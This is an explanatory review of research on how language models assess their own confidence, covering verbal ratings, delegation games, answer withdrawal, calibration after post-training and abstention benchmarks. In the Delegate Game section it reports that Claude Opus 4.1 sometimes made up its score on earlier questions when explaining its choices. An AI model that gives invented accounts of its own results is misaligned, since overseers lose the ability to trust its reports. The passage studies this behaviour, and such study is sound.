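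A rating scale can also be nearly useless for a particular model. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked Gemma 4 31B to rate its answers to hard academic questions from 0 to 100. The model answered 100 more than 98% of the time, so the ratings could hardly be used to rank its answers. When it used ten verbal labels instead on the same test, its ratings varied enough to help predict which answers it would later withdraw.

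A verbal label of confidence may not stand for the same probability to a model as to a reader. Kissling and colleagues found that even the largest pretrained models they tested did not accurately represent the meaning of confidence expressions.

Stated confidence can differ from token probabilities because the model computes it at a different point. Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's hidden state at the position just before the answer, which produces the answer's first token. Unlike the changes described earlier, which were made just after the answer, these affected stated confidence no more than changes at a control position did. The model therefore seems to rate its confidence mainly by evaluating the finished answer.

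### Predictions and answer probabilities in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested whether 27 open and 6 proprietary models could identify which kinds of visual task they were bad at, such as counting objects or solving maths problems from a picture. Before answering any test questions, each model saw a description of a task and two examples, then predicted how many of 100 such questions it would answer correctly.

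The open models predicted an average of 84% and scored 72%. Some of the strongest proprietary models underestimated their scores, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18 percentage points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% overall and scored 87%, but its lowest prediction was for finding details in high-resolution images, where it scored 94%.

An open model's predictions were close to guessing at identifying which of two kinds of task it did worse on. They were right 52% of the time. Using the other open models' average accuracy instead gave the right answer 94% of the time, because most tasks that are hard for one model are hard for all of them.

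To isolate weaknesses specific to one model, Kim and Moon calculated how accurate it should be at each task given the other models' results, and recorded where it did better or worse. They did the same with its predictions, then correlated the two sets of differences. A correlation of 0 means the predictions contain nothing specific to that model.

They also scored the average probability that a model gave to its own replies while answering, without telling it whether the replies were right.

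| Report | Open models (average) | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated prediction before answering | 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.45 |
| Answer probability, five questions per task | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Answer probability, all questions | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

A model's answer probabilities contained information about its weaknesses that was mostly missing from its stated predictions. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions scored −0.01, so this information was specific to the model.

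Timing does not seem to explain the difference between stated predictions and answer probabilities. A stated prediction is at a disadvantage because it comes before the model has tried anything, but confidence stated right after each answer still scored only 0.13. The size of the difference is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap. For the open models, they run from −0.03 to 0.28 for stated predictions and from 0.18 to 0.34 for answer probabilities on five questions. The scores are also for whole kinds of task, so they do not show how well either measure would identify individual wrong answers.

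Kim and Moon trained three open models to predict their own accuracy. On kinds of task left out of training, the average prediction improved to within about two points of their actual accuracy. But training on their own results taught the models no more about which tasks were hard for them than training on another model's results did.

### Answering or delegating

A model that states a number may be imitating how people talk about confidence. Animals cannot describe their confidence at all, so psychologists test it by letting them opt out of difficult trials. Christopher Ackerman adapted this idea for language models in the Delegate Game, which Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tried on 17 models. The game works as follows:

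1. The model answers a set of questions in a baseline test.
2. A new prompt shows it 50 other questions from the same dataset, with its own earlier answers. The prompt also shows which questions a fictional teammate answered correctly, but not what the teammate answered.
3. For each new question, the model either answers or passes the question to the teammate. Its goal is to maximize the number of correct answers by the team.
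4. Ackerman compares these choices with the model's results in the baseline test.

If a model can delegate questions to a teammate that is right 40% of the time, it should answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 40%. To do well, it needs a signal that ranks questions by how likely it is to answer them correctly, and a suitable threshold for delegating.

A model could also delegate questions that look difficult. Ackerman therefore measured the correlation between the model's choices and its baseline results while controlling for the question's subject, its length, the kind of answer required and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For models that return token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

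The remaining correlation was at most 0.3 for any model on any of the four question sets, though many of the correlations were statistically significant. A model can use its signal well and still score low on this test if the signal is a poor guide to correctness. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman compared the model's choices with the spread of its baseline option probabilities. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

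The model could either write an answer or delegate in the same reply, so the possible answers might influence the choice directly. In a control version, the model first chose whether to answer, and it saw the question again only if it had chosen to answer. Most of the models Ackerman retested still showed the effect, though it was smaller.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than either it or its teammate would have been alone, by 5.4 percentage points on multiple-choice science questions (GPQA) and 8.6 on short factual ones (SimpleQA). In nearly every case, OpenAI's models answered too often, which may explain GPT-5's weak results. Claude Opus 4.1 also did poorly. When free to explain its choices, it sometimes made up its score on the 50 earlier questions, for example claiming 11 right in one explanation and 32 in another.

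Surface cues often influenced the models' choices about whether to delegate as much as their own uncertainty did, and nearly 30% of the cues that predicted delegation were misleading. For example, several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they did better on those than on average. When Ackerman asked the models how confident they were, their ratings generally followed surface cues more closely than their choices in the game did, and followed the probabilities they gave to the answer options less closely.

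In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, eight of 11 models raised their accuracy by delegating on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on SimpleQA's short-answer factual questions. The report also tested each set in the other format to find out whether the subject or the format caused the difference. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when they could see answer options, and fewer models succeeded on the science questions without them.

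Accuracy in the game depends on how often a model delegates and what happens when it changes its answer, as well as on how well it judges what it knows. A model that is unsure and guesses again has at least a 25% chance of being right with four options, but almost none with a short factual answer. This may be why models seemed to need to see the right answer to judge whether they knew it. Grok 3 had a significant signal on all four question sets after controls for surface cues, but it delegated too much.

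The gap was much less apparent when the interim report correlated choices with baseline results instead of measuring accuracy gained. Ackerman's final analysis found no significant difference between the formats (P = 0.08), though there could still be a modest one.

### Committing to an answer or withdrawing it

Kumaran tested whether stated confidence is mainly an estimate of correctness or a sign of what the model will do next. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. A later prompt showed each model its answer and let it either commit to giving that answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The models were not told about this choice before they rated their confidence.

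Kumaran then compared how well confidence predicted whether the model would withdraw its answer with how well it predicted whether the answer was correct. When the model stated its confidence in verbal labels, the AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for withdrawal than for correctness in all eight combinations of model and test. For confidence calculated from option probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02.

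A model's stated confidence could predict whether it commits to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right, even if that confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model commits to an answer whenever it would state a confidence of at least 80%, and otherwise declines. Its stated confidence then predicts every decision, even if it is a poor guide to which answers are right.

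Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that option probabilities could predict and tested what was left. He also did the reverse, removing the part of the option probabilities that stated confidence could predict. The table gives median AUROCs.

| Part of the confidence tested | Predicting the decision | Predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.49 |
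| Specific to option probabilities | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Part of the stated confidence therefore helped predict the decision but carried no information about whether the answer was correct. This part was not random noise in the ratings, because noise would not have helped predict the decision.

Seeing its own finished answer may bias both the model's rating and its decision, since it makes both after answering, whereas the option probabilities come from the moment of choosing. In the experiment with city latitudes, seeing an answer raised Gemma's confidence in it.

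The test also depends on option probabilities being a good measure of the evidence for an answer, and they are a worse measure in models that reason at length before answering. Kumaran tested four such models, and stated confidence predicted correctness better than option probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. Stated confidence still predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test.

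Probes of the hidden state right after the answer gave similar results. In Gemma 4, a probe trained to predict whether the model would later withdraw its answer had an AUROC of 0.94, although the model had not yet seen the prompt that offered the choice. A probe trained to predict correctness from the same position reached only 0.66. The training labels therefore affect what a probe measures, and using a probe trained on withdrawn answers to identify wrong answers would be misleading.

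In the earlier study of Gemma 3, Kumaran and colleagues also found signs of correctness in the model's hidden states at positions where changing those states did not affect its stated confidence.

Kumaran tested whether the signal behind Gemma 4's stated confidence affects its decision about whether to withdraw an answer. He found the direction in the model's hidden states that separated high confidence ratings from low ones, removed the part it shared with the matching direction for option probabilities, and added the rest to the hidden state as the model decided. Pushing towards low confidence made Gemma withdraw more answers. The direction specific to option probabilities also changed its decisions, so Gemma seems to draw on both signals. An earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), gave a model explicit confidence thresholds for answering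 and found that calibrated confidence best predicted when it abstained.

### Questioning the answer

Users often respond to an answer with "Are you sure?" In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested this challenge and a blunter one, "You are wrong!", on 200 maths and reasoning questions. They gave each challenge in a separate conversation, after the same first answer.

| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost | Right after "You are wrong!" | Right answers lost |
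|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 72 | 114 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 9 | 49 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 2 | 166 | 14 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 6 | 77 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, but fewer than a quarter when told it was wrong. Claude showed the opposite pattern, abandoning more right answers when told it was wrong. If models gave up the answers they were least confident in, both should have abandoned more right answers when contradicted than when questioned. Instead, they seem to have learned specific reactions to specific phrases. The study used only one wording for each challenge and did not test how often the answers would change if the model tried again without being challenged.

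The models also stated their confidence from 1 to 100. Saadat and Nemzer scored each model by adding these numbers for right answers and subtracting them for wrong ones. They concluded that Gemini, with the highest total (13,795), was the best calibrated. But Gemini got 169 answers right and 31 wrong, so it would have scored 13,800 by stating 100 every time. The total therefore does not show that Gemini was more confident when it was right.

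The totals are more informative for GPT-5.2 and Claude. Given how many answers each model got right and wrong, GPT-5.2's average confidence must have been at least 29 points lower on wrong answers than on right ones, and Claude's at least 24 points lower. Their stated confidence therefore helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, yet each model abandoned most of its right answers under one of the challenges.

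Confidence can influence how a model responds to disagreement. In an experiment with city latitudes, Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma 3 12B's first answer and told it that an adviser had chosen the other option. Even when they described the adviser as right only 50% of the time, no better than chance, Gemma usually switched unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. When they described the adviser as 70% accurate, the cut-off rose to 0.96. A model that weighed the advice correctly would have kept any answer with initial confidence above 0.5 against the 50% adviser and above 0.7 against the 70% adviser.

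### Asking in another language

The language of a question can also change how often a model hedges when it does not know the answer. In their study of Arab culture, Aijaz and colleagues counted how often models hedged, with replies such as "I don't know", about facts they did not know. Llama 3.1 8B hedged on 51.5% of these facts in Arabic and 5.0% in English. All five models hedged more in Arabic, though the size of the gap varied.

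Knowing more facts in English cannot directly explain this difference, because each percentage covers only facts the model did not know in that language. The probes described earlier also found a strong signal in Llama's hidden states. Their score combines the two languages, so the signal could be weaker in one of them. Still, a tenfold difference in hedging more likely reflects how the model learned to reply in each language.

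### One self-assessment or several

When two reports disagree, both may come from the same self-assessment. Suppose a model's only signal gives an answer a 60% chance of being right. The model might state 95% because it has learned to sound sure, delegate the question because it answers only above 70%, and keep the answer when a user asks whether it is sure. Grok's excessive delegation and Llama's hedging in Arabic could each come from a single signal with different thresholds. Even the opposite reactions of GPT-5.2 and Claude could, if each phrase has its own threshold.

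If all the reports drew on a single signal, however, they should rank questions in much the same order, apart from noise. Kumaran's results are hard to reconcile with this, because the part of stated confidence unrelated to option probabilities still predicted the model's decisions. The vision-language results also count against a single signal, since confidence stated right after answering missed much of the information in the answer probabilities.

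The signals for stated confidence and option probabilities may be more separate in some models than in others. Kumaran compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the layers that best predicted the decision to withdraw an answer, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.48 in Gemma 4 but about 0.80 in Gemma 3. The two directions in Gemma 3 were so close that Kumaran did not try to separate their effects. Even in Gemma 3, confidence stated in words predicted the decision to withdraw better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

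## The effects of model size and of training after pretraining

Models from the same company can assess themselves differently, as Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 do, and the most likely causes are size and training. A larger model might improve in any of three separate ways: knowing more answers, giving probabilities closer to its actual success rate, or better distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it cannot.

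These need not go together. If a small model is right 30% of the time and a larger one 60%, each could give every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall success rate, as Forecaster A did. Both models would then be perfectly calibrated, but their confidence ratings would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Size

The cleanest evidence on size comes from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who compared models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters with the same design and the same amount of training text. Calibration improved with size in almost every case on multiple-choice questions, and it also improved when the models judged single options as true or false. Greater accuracy doesn't seem to be the reason, since calibration was no better on the BIG-Bench tasks where accuracy was high.

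P(IK) also became better calibrated on trivia as model size increased. Larger predictors trained only on trivia generally had higher AUROC on arithmetic, last-word prediction and Python functions too. In these four models, knowledge, calibration and discrimination mostly improved together.

Later work suggests that good calibration does not require a large model. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence by how often 50 sampled answers to a question agreed, counting answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", as the same. They tested models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters on trivia, harder factual questions and mathematics. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated in nearly every test when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Size made no significant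 difference, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

A model can be calibrated in this sense while knowing very little. If its most common answer to each hard question makes up only 5% of the samples, the model is calibrated on those questions as long as that answer is right about 5% of the time. The small models of 2022 may have done worse because they had to compare listed options and reply with a letter, which is itself a skill.

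Larger models know more. In the study of Arab culture by Aijaz and colleagues, Gemma 4 12B knew 6.5% of the facts in Arabic and 10.0% in English, while Gemma 4 31B knew 12.9% and 17.0%. But a probe separated known from unknown facts slightly less well in the larger model, with an AUROC of 0.890 compared with 0.923 in the smaller one. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that the larger model's knowledge is harder to extract with a linear probe. The two probes' tasks may also have differed in difficulty, because each probe had to separate its own model's known and unknown facts. If the larger model had learned its additional facts less firmly, they would be harder to distinguish from the facts it did not know.

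One pair of models is weak evidence of a trend, and other results suggest the opposite. Of the six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues probed on trivia, the largest had the highest AUROC. Among the Qwen2.5 models that Park and colleagues tested, d′ on trivia also rose with size before any training in self-assessment. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to list everything they knew about a topic, and checked whether the models listed too much, too little or the right amount. Every kind of model tested showed some awareness of how much it knew once it was large enough.

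### Newer models predicting their own success

Newer commercial models differ from older ones in their data and training as well as their size. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether more capable models predict their own success better. Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks and attempted the tasks separately.

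Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks they solved above those they failed, as measured by AUROC. In the Llama and GPT families, neither overconfidence nor AUROC showed a trend with general ability. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident, and their AUROC seemed to rise, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

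In a second experiment, each model received nine programming contracts in turn and could accept or decline each one. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. A model would therefore earn nothing on average if it accepted every contract or declined every contract, and an average of 50 cents per contract offered if it accepted only the ones it could solve.

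After seeing the results of its first few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the new ones, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, but it could already distinguish to some extent between tasks it would complete and tasks it would fail, and this ability became profitable once it accepted fewer contracts. GPT-4.1 also saw its failures but hardly changed its forecasts, and its profit stayed near zero.

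In the third experiment, models worked on longer software repairs and forecast after every step whether they would succeed. Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, forecast no better than the others and sometimes worse. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly than on tasks they solved.

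The newest models in these tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, and some later models are less overconfident. In the visual tests by Kim and Moon, GPT-6.1 Terra predicted its average score almost exactly but did not predict which kinds of task were unusually hard for it, so a model can correct its general level of confidence without getting better at telling which tasks it will do well on.

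### Why reinforcement learning sharpens probabilities

Pretraining favours probabilities that match frequencies. As with P(IK), if an answer is right 70% of the time, the cross-entropy penalty is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 0.7. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers has a different effect. Suppose a model chooses between two options on many similar questions, and the option that looks better, A, is right 70% of the time. If the model picks A with probability p, its average reward is

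0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

The reward is highest when the model always picks A (p = 1), which earns 0.7 on average. Picking A 70% of the time earns only 0.58. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although the model has learned nothing new about whether A is right.

Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. The models' answer probabilities looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the calibration.

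With two options, this correction divides the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 2.5. If the model gives A a probability of 0.95, the log-odds are ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94. Dividing by 2.5 gives 1.18, and converting back gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.18) ≈ 0.76. The same correction changes 0.99 to 0.86 and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

The same temperature worked on three tests, so training had probably stretched the log-odds by a similar factor on all of them. With two options, changing the temperature never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. The correction's success suggests that training had distorted the probabilities without destroying the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that changing the temperature could not repair.

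OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made a similar comparison well known. It plotted GPT-4's confidence in its answers to part of MMLU against how often those answers were right, before and after post-training. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

### Calibration of meaning after post-training

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretraining should make a base model's confidence in the meaning of its answers well calibrated. Suppose that on certain questions the model gives 70% of the probability to the largest group of answers with the same meaning, but that group is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its pretraining penalty by giving every answer in the group a little less probability. Training should make this easy improvement, provided the model can estimate, before its first word, how likely it is to give each answer, even if it doesn't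 know which answer is right.

To test this, they trained adapters to predict, from a school maths problem alone, the spread of final answers a model would produce. They used five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three styles of response. The models were better calibrated where the adapters predicted the spread more accurately, as the theory implies.

Post-training often worsened this calibration, usually by making models overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that training on preferences is responsible. The base version and a version also trained on example replies were better calibrated than the third. That version was trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and it was significantly miscalibrated. Unlike preference training, training on example replies uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining.

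Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on maths problems, because a model usually cannot predict its answer until it has done the working. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their attempts at a school maths problem often ended in different answers, but the most common answer was almost always right. If 60% of attempts agree on an answer that is nearly certain to be right, a confidence of 60% is far too low. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on school maths, but overconfident on a harder set of mostly competition problems.

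### Rewards that score stated confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

c − (q − c)²

The part after the minus sign is the Brier score for a single answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

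p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right, and it is then p². The model therefore gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while a confidence of 1 gives 0.2.

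Without the reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Under the combined reward, that strategy scores 0, and a calibrated answer with any chance of being right scores higher on average. If cross-entropy replaced the Brier score, a calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would score higher.

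The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The table compares the base model with versions trained on each reward. The last three columns are averages over six other datasets, including trivia, science and maths.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | AUROC | ECE |
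|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Rewarding only correctness reduced the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy moved closer to the model's very high confidence, not because the model became better at judging its answers. It got 37% of the questions wrong, so it would have had the same ECE, and the same AUROC of 0.50, if it had stated 100% confidence every time. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, the ECE rose.

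Adding the Brier score barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and improved both calibration and discrimination. Part of that gain may come from detecting that a paragraph is missing, which is easier than judging whether a remembered fact is right. But discrimination was nearly as good on the other datasets, which had no paragraphs removed, though calibration there was still poor. When the model gave several conflicting answers to the same question, its confidence in them could add up to more than 100%.

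The model trained only for correctness also had useful information that its stated confidence did not convey. On HotpotQA, the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72. Training with the Brier score may therefore have partly taught the model to report a signal it already had. Prompting the correctness-only model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the model trained on the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 without such a discussion.

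The method also worked when the researchers trained on maths. Accuracy on three sets of maths problems was about 73% with either reward, but the ECE was 0.10 with the Brier score and 0.26 without it.

*RL-ARC* (2026) uses a reward that depends on the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) bases the reward on entropy instead of marking each answer right or wrong. If entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, a model trained this way may learn to report how consistent its answers are, and so remain confident in errors it repeats.

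### Answers and abstentions in current models

Chatbot users rarely see a confidence score, but they can see whether a model answers or declines. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. It has 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models cannot look anything up and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. A second model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

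The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The test also reports a hallucination rate, the share of incorrect replies among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly (81% of the remaining 61%).

The next table shows how several leading models have done since then. The 2025 figures come from Jackson and colleagues, and the later ones come from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test. The last row uses *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. Some values are calculated from rounded published figures and may be off by a few points.

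| Model | Results from | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 56% | 40% | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | 22% | 49% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
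| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

The highest accuracy has doubled in about a year, and the most accurate model now gives far fewer wrong answers. But when the best models don't answer correctly, they still often give a wrong answer instead of declining. Claude Fable 5.2 does so in more than half of these cases.

The hallucination rate is an imperfect measure of self-assessment, because a model can lower it by declining questions at random. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines a random half. It then gets 30 right and 20 wrong, and its hallucination rate falls from 100% to 29%, because only 20 of the 70 questions it didn't get right were wrong answers. This may help explain why LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, had one of the lowest rates in December 2026, at 8%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found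 that accuracy rises strongly with size among models with public weights, so such a small model probably declines most of the questions.

The hallucination rate can also rise without self-assessment getting worse. Suppose a model declines 20 of 100 questions and answers 20 wrongly. If a new version learns the answers to 10 of the questions the old one declined, the rate rises from 50% (20 of 40) to 67% (20 of 30), although the number of wrong answers stays the same.

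Successive versions of a model provide better evidence. At its launch, Gemini 3 Pro was 14 percentage points more accurate than the previous leader, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, but it guessed about as readily as earlier versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut wrong answers by about 18 points while losing only one point of accuracy. If Gemini 3 Pro had withheld as many answers at random, it would have lost about 11 points of accuracy. Unless Gemini 3.1 Pro had learned many new facts, it must have been fairly good at choosing which questions to decline.

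Claude Fable 5.1 changed in the opposite direction, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it attempted more questions than other recent Claude models. Its correct and incorrect answers each rose by about 1.8 points compared with Fable 5, which left its score unchanged. A model would show this pattern if it began to answer questions it had an even chance of getting right. Claude Opus 5 also guessed more than its predecessor. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the model's score rose by 7 points and its hallucination rate by 14 points, to 50%.

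Accuracy and self-assessment have therefore not improved together consistently. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but Artificial Analysis ranked it third by overall score. In December, versions of Claude Fable 5.2 had the three highest accuracies, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. How often a model declines to answer seems to depend more on its post-training than on how much it knows.

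## Recognizing a right answer and producing one

A model that declines to answer a question may still judge an answer that someone else suggests. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, noticed this in GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model. It declined most requests for little-known facts but did not decline in the same way when asked whether a stated fact was true. A model can also be better at recognizing right answers than at producing them, or the reverse. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. If models are much better at recognizing right answers, a model could improve its results by writing several answers and keeping the one it judges best.

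### Why the gap should depend on the task

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. One can find the factors of 8,633 by hand by dividing it by each prime in turn, but the first that works is 89, the 24th prime. Checking the answer 89 × 97 takes only one multiplication, so a person who could not have found the factors can still be certain that they are right.

A model can't calculate whether Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District. It needs the same fact to confirm that claim as it does to name the capital, so the gap between recognizing the right answer and producing it should be narrow.

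The gap between recognizing a right answer and producing one need not be zero, however, because a weak memory may be enough for recognition. People often pick out a name from a list after failing to recall it. Davidson and colleagues add that a model producing an answer has to choose each token from its whole vocabulary, whereas a model judging an answer chooses between two words. They also describe a third kind of gap, in matters of taste, where a reader can admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him.

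### Whether judging improves faster than answering

Kadavath and colleagues concluded in 2022 that models' ability to judge their own answers improves faster with size than their ability to produce correct ones. They compared the accuracy of all a model's sampled answers with the accuracy of those to which it gave a P(True) above 0.5. Both rose with model size, but the second was higher and rose more.

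That difference can grow even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If a small model is right 5% of the time, 9.5% of its accepted answers are right, which is 4.5 points above its overall accuracy. If a larger model is right 40% of the time, 57% of its accepted answers are right, and the difference is 17 points.

The comparison also pools answers to different questions. Suppose a model always answers one question correctly and another incorrectly, and assigns a P(True) of 0.9 to every answer to the first and 0.1 to every answer to the second. Accuracy is 50% overall and 100% among the answers it rates above 0.5. But the ratings come from recognizing which question is harder, so they can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

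Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap in a way that avoids this. For a question x, model f gives answer y with probability f(y | x). A judge g rates each answer, and a function w turns the rating into a weight, such as 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities for each question add up to 1, gives a new distribution f′. If J is the average score over all questions,

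gap(f, g) = J(f′) − J(f)

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question, and four are right. It then judges its own answers and accepts three of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 0.4 for all ten answers to 0.6 for the five it accepted, so the gap is 0.2. If it accepted every answer, the gap would be zero. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. Here it is 0.2 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.33.

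The models tested had only been through pretraining, and the tests used 128 answers to each question. On maths problems, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining, provided the model wrote out its reasoning before scoring an answer. The plain gap showed no such trend, and the smallest models gained nothing under nearly every method of judging. The 2022 claim therefore has some support in mathematics, but that depends on how one measures the gap and how the model judges answers.

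The results below are for three Qwen2 models. The factual questions are ones people typed into a search engine, and the puzzles are four-by-four Sudoku grids.

| Parameters | Factual questions: accuracy | Gap (points) | Sudoku: accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

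On factual questions, the gap stayed below one point at every size, as one would expect from the example of the capital. Sudoku is more like factoring, because checking a grid only means looking for repeated numbers. Yet checking would help only the largest model, whose accuracy would nearly triple. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models could not reason well enough even to check a grid.

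### Choosing among its own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had 14 models write several answers to the same question, then showed each model its own answers and asked it to choose the best. They compared the chosen answer's score with that of a randomly picked one.

Choosing among answers hardly improved the models' results. Across trivia, school maths, questions that invite misconceptions and open-ended instructions, the only statistically significant gains were on trivia, where Llama 2 70B improved by 3.2 percentage points and GPT-3.5 by 2.1. GPT-4 Turbo went from 79.9% to 80.1% on trivia and from 93.6% to 94.3% on school maths. Llama 2 7B scored 20.2% on trivia, far below the 37.1% expected from picking at random, though this may reflect its trouble with numbered lists more than its knowledge.

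A test of this kind can miss a model's real ability to recognize right answers, because a judge can only help when the model's answers disagree. Suppose that all of a model's answers are right on 60 of 100 questions, all are wrong on 30, and half are right on the other 10. A random pick would be right 65% of the time, and a perfect judge's pick only 70%. Jiang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's answers more likely to agree than at a temperature of 1.

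How well models choose the right answer also depends on the wrong answers offered. When the researchers replaced the wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions, which made poor alternatives, models chose the right answer much more often than a random pick would have. They could not pick it out from among their own plausible mistakes. Kadavath and colleagues had found the same difficulty with P(True).

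Two older models, Flan-T5 XXL and Flan-UL2, gained between four and six points on both the trivia and the misconception questions. Their pretraining included filling in missing stretches of text, in addition to or instead of predicting the next token. Jiang and colleagues suspect that next-token training helps models produce right answers more than it helps them recognize right answers, though the Flan models also differ from the others in their data.

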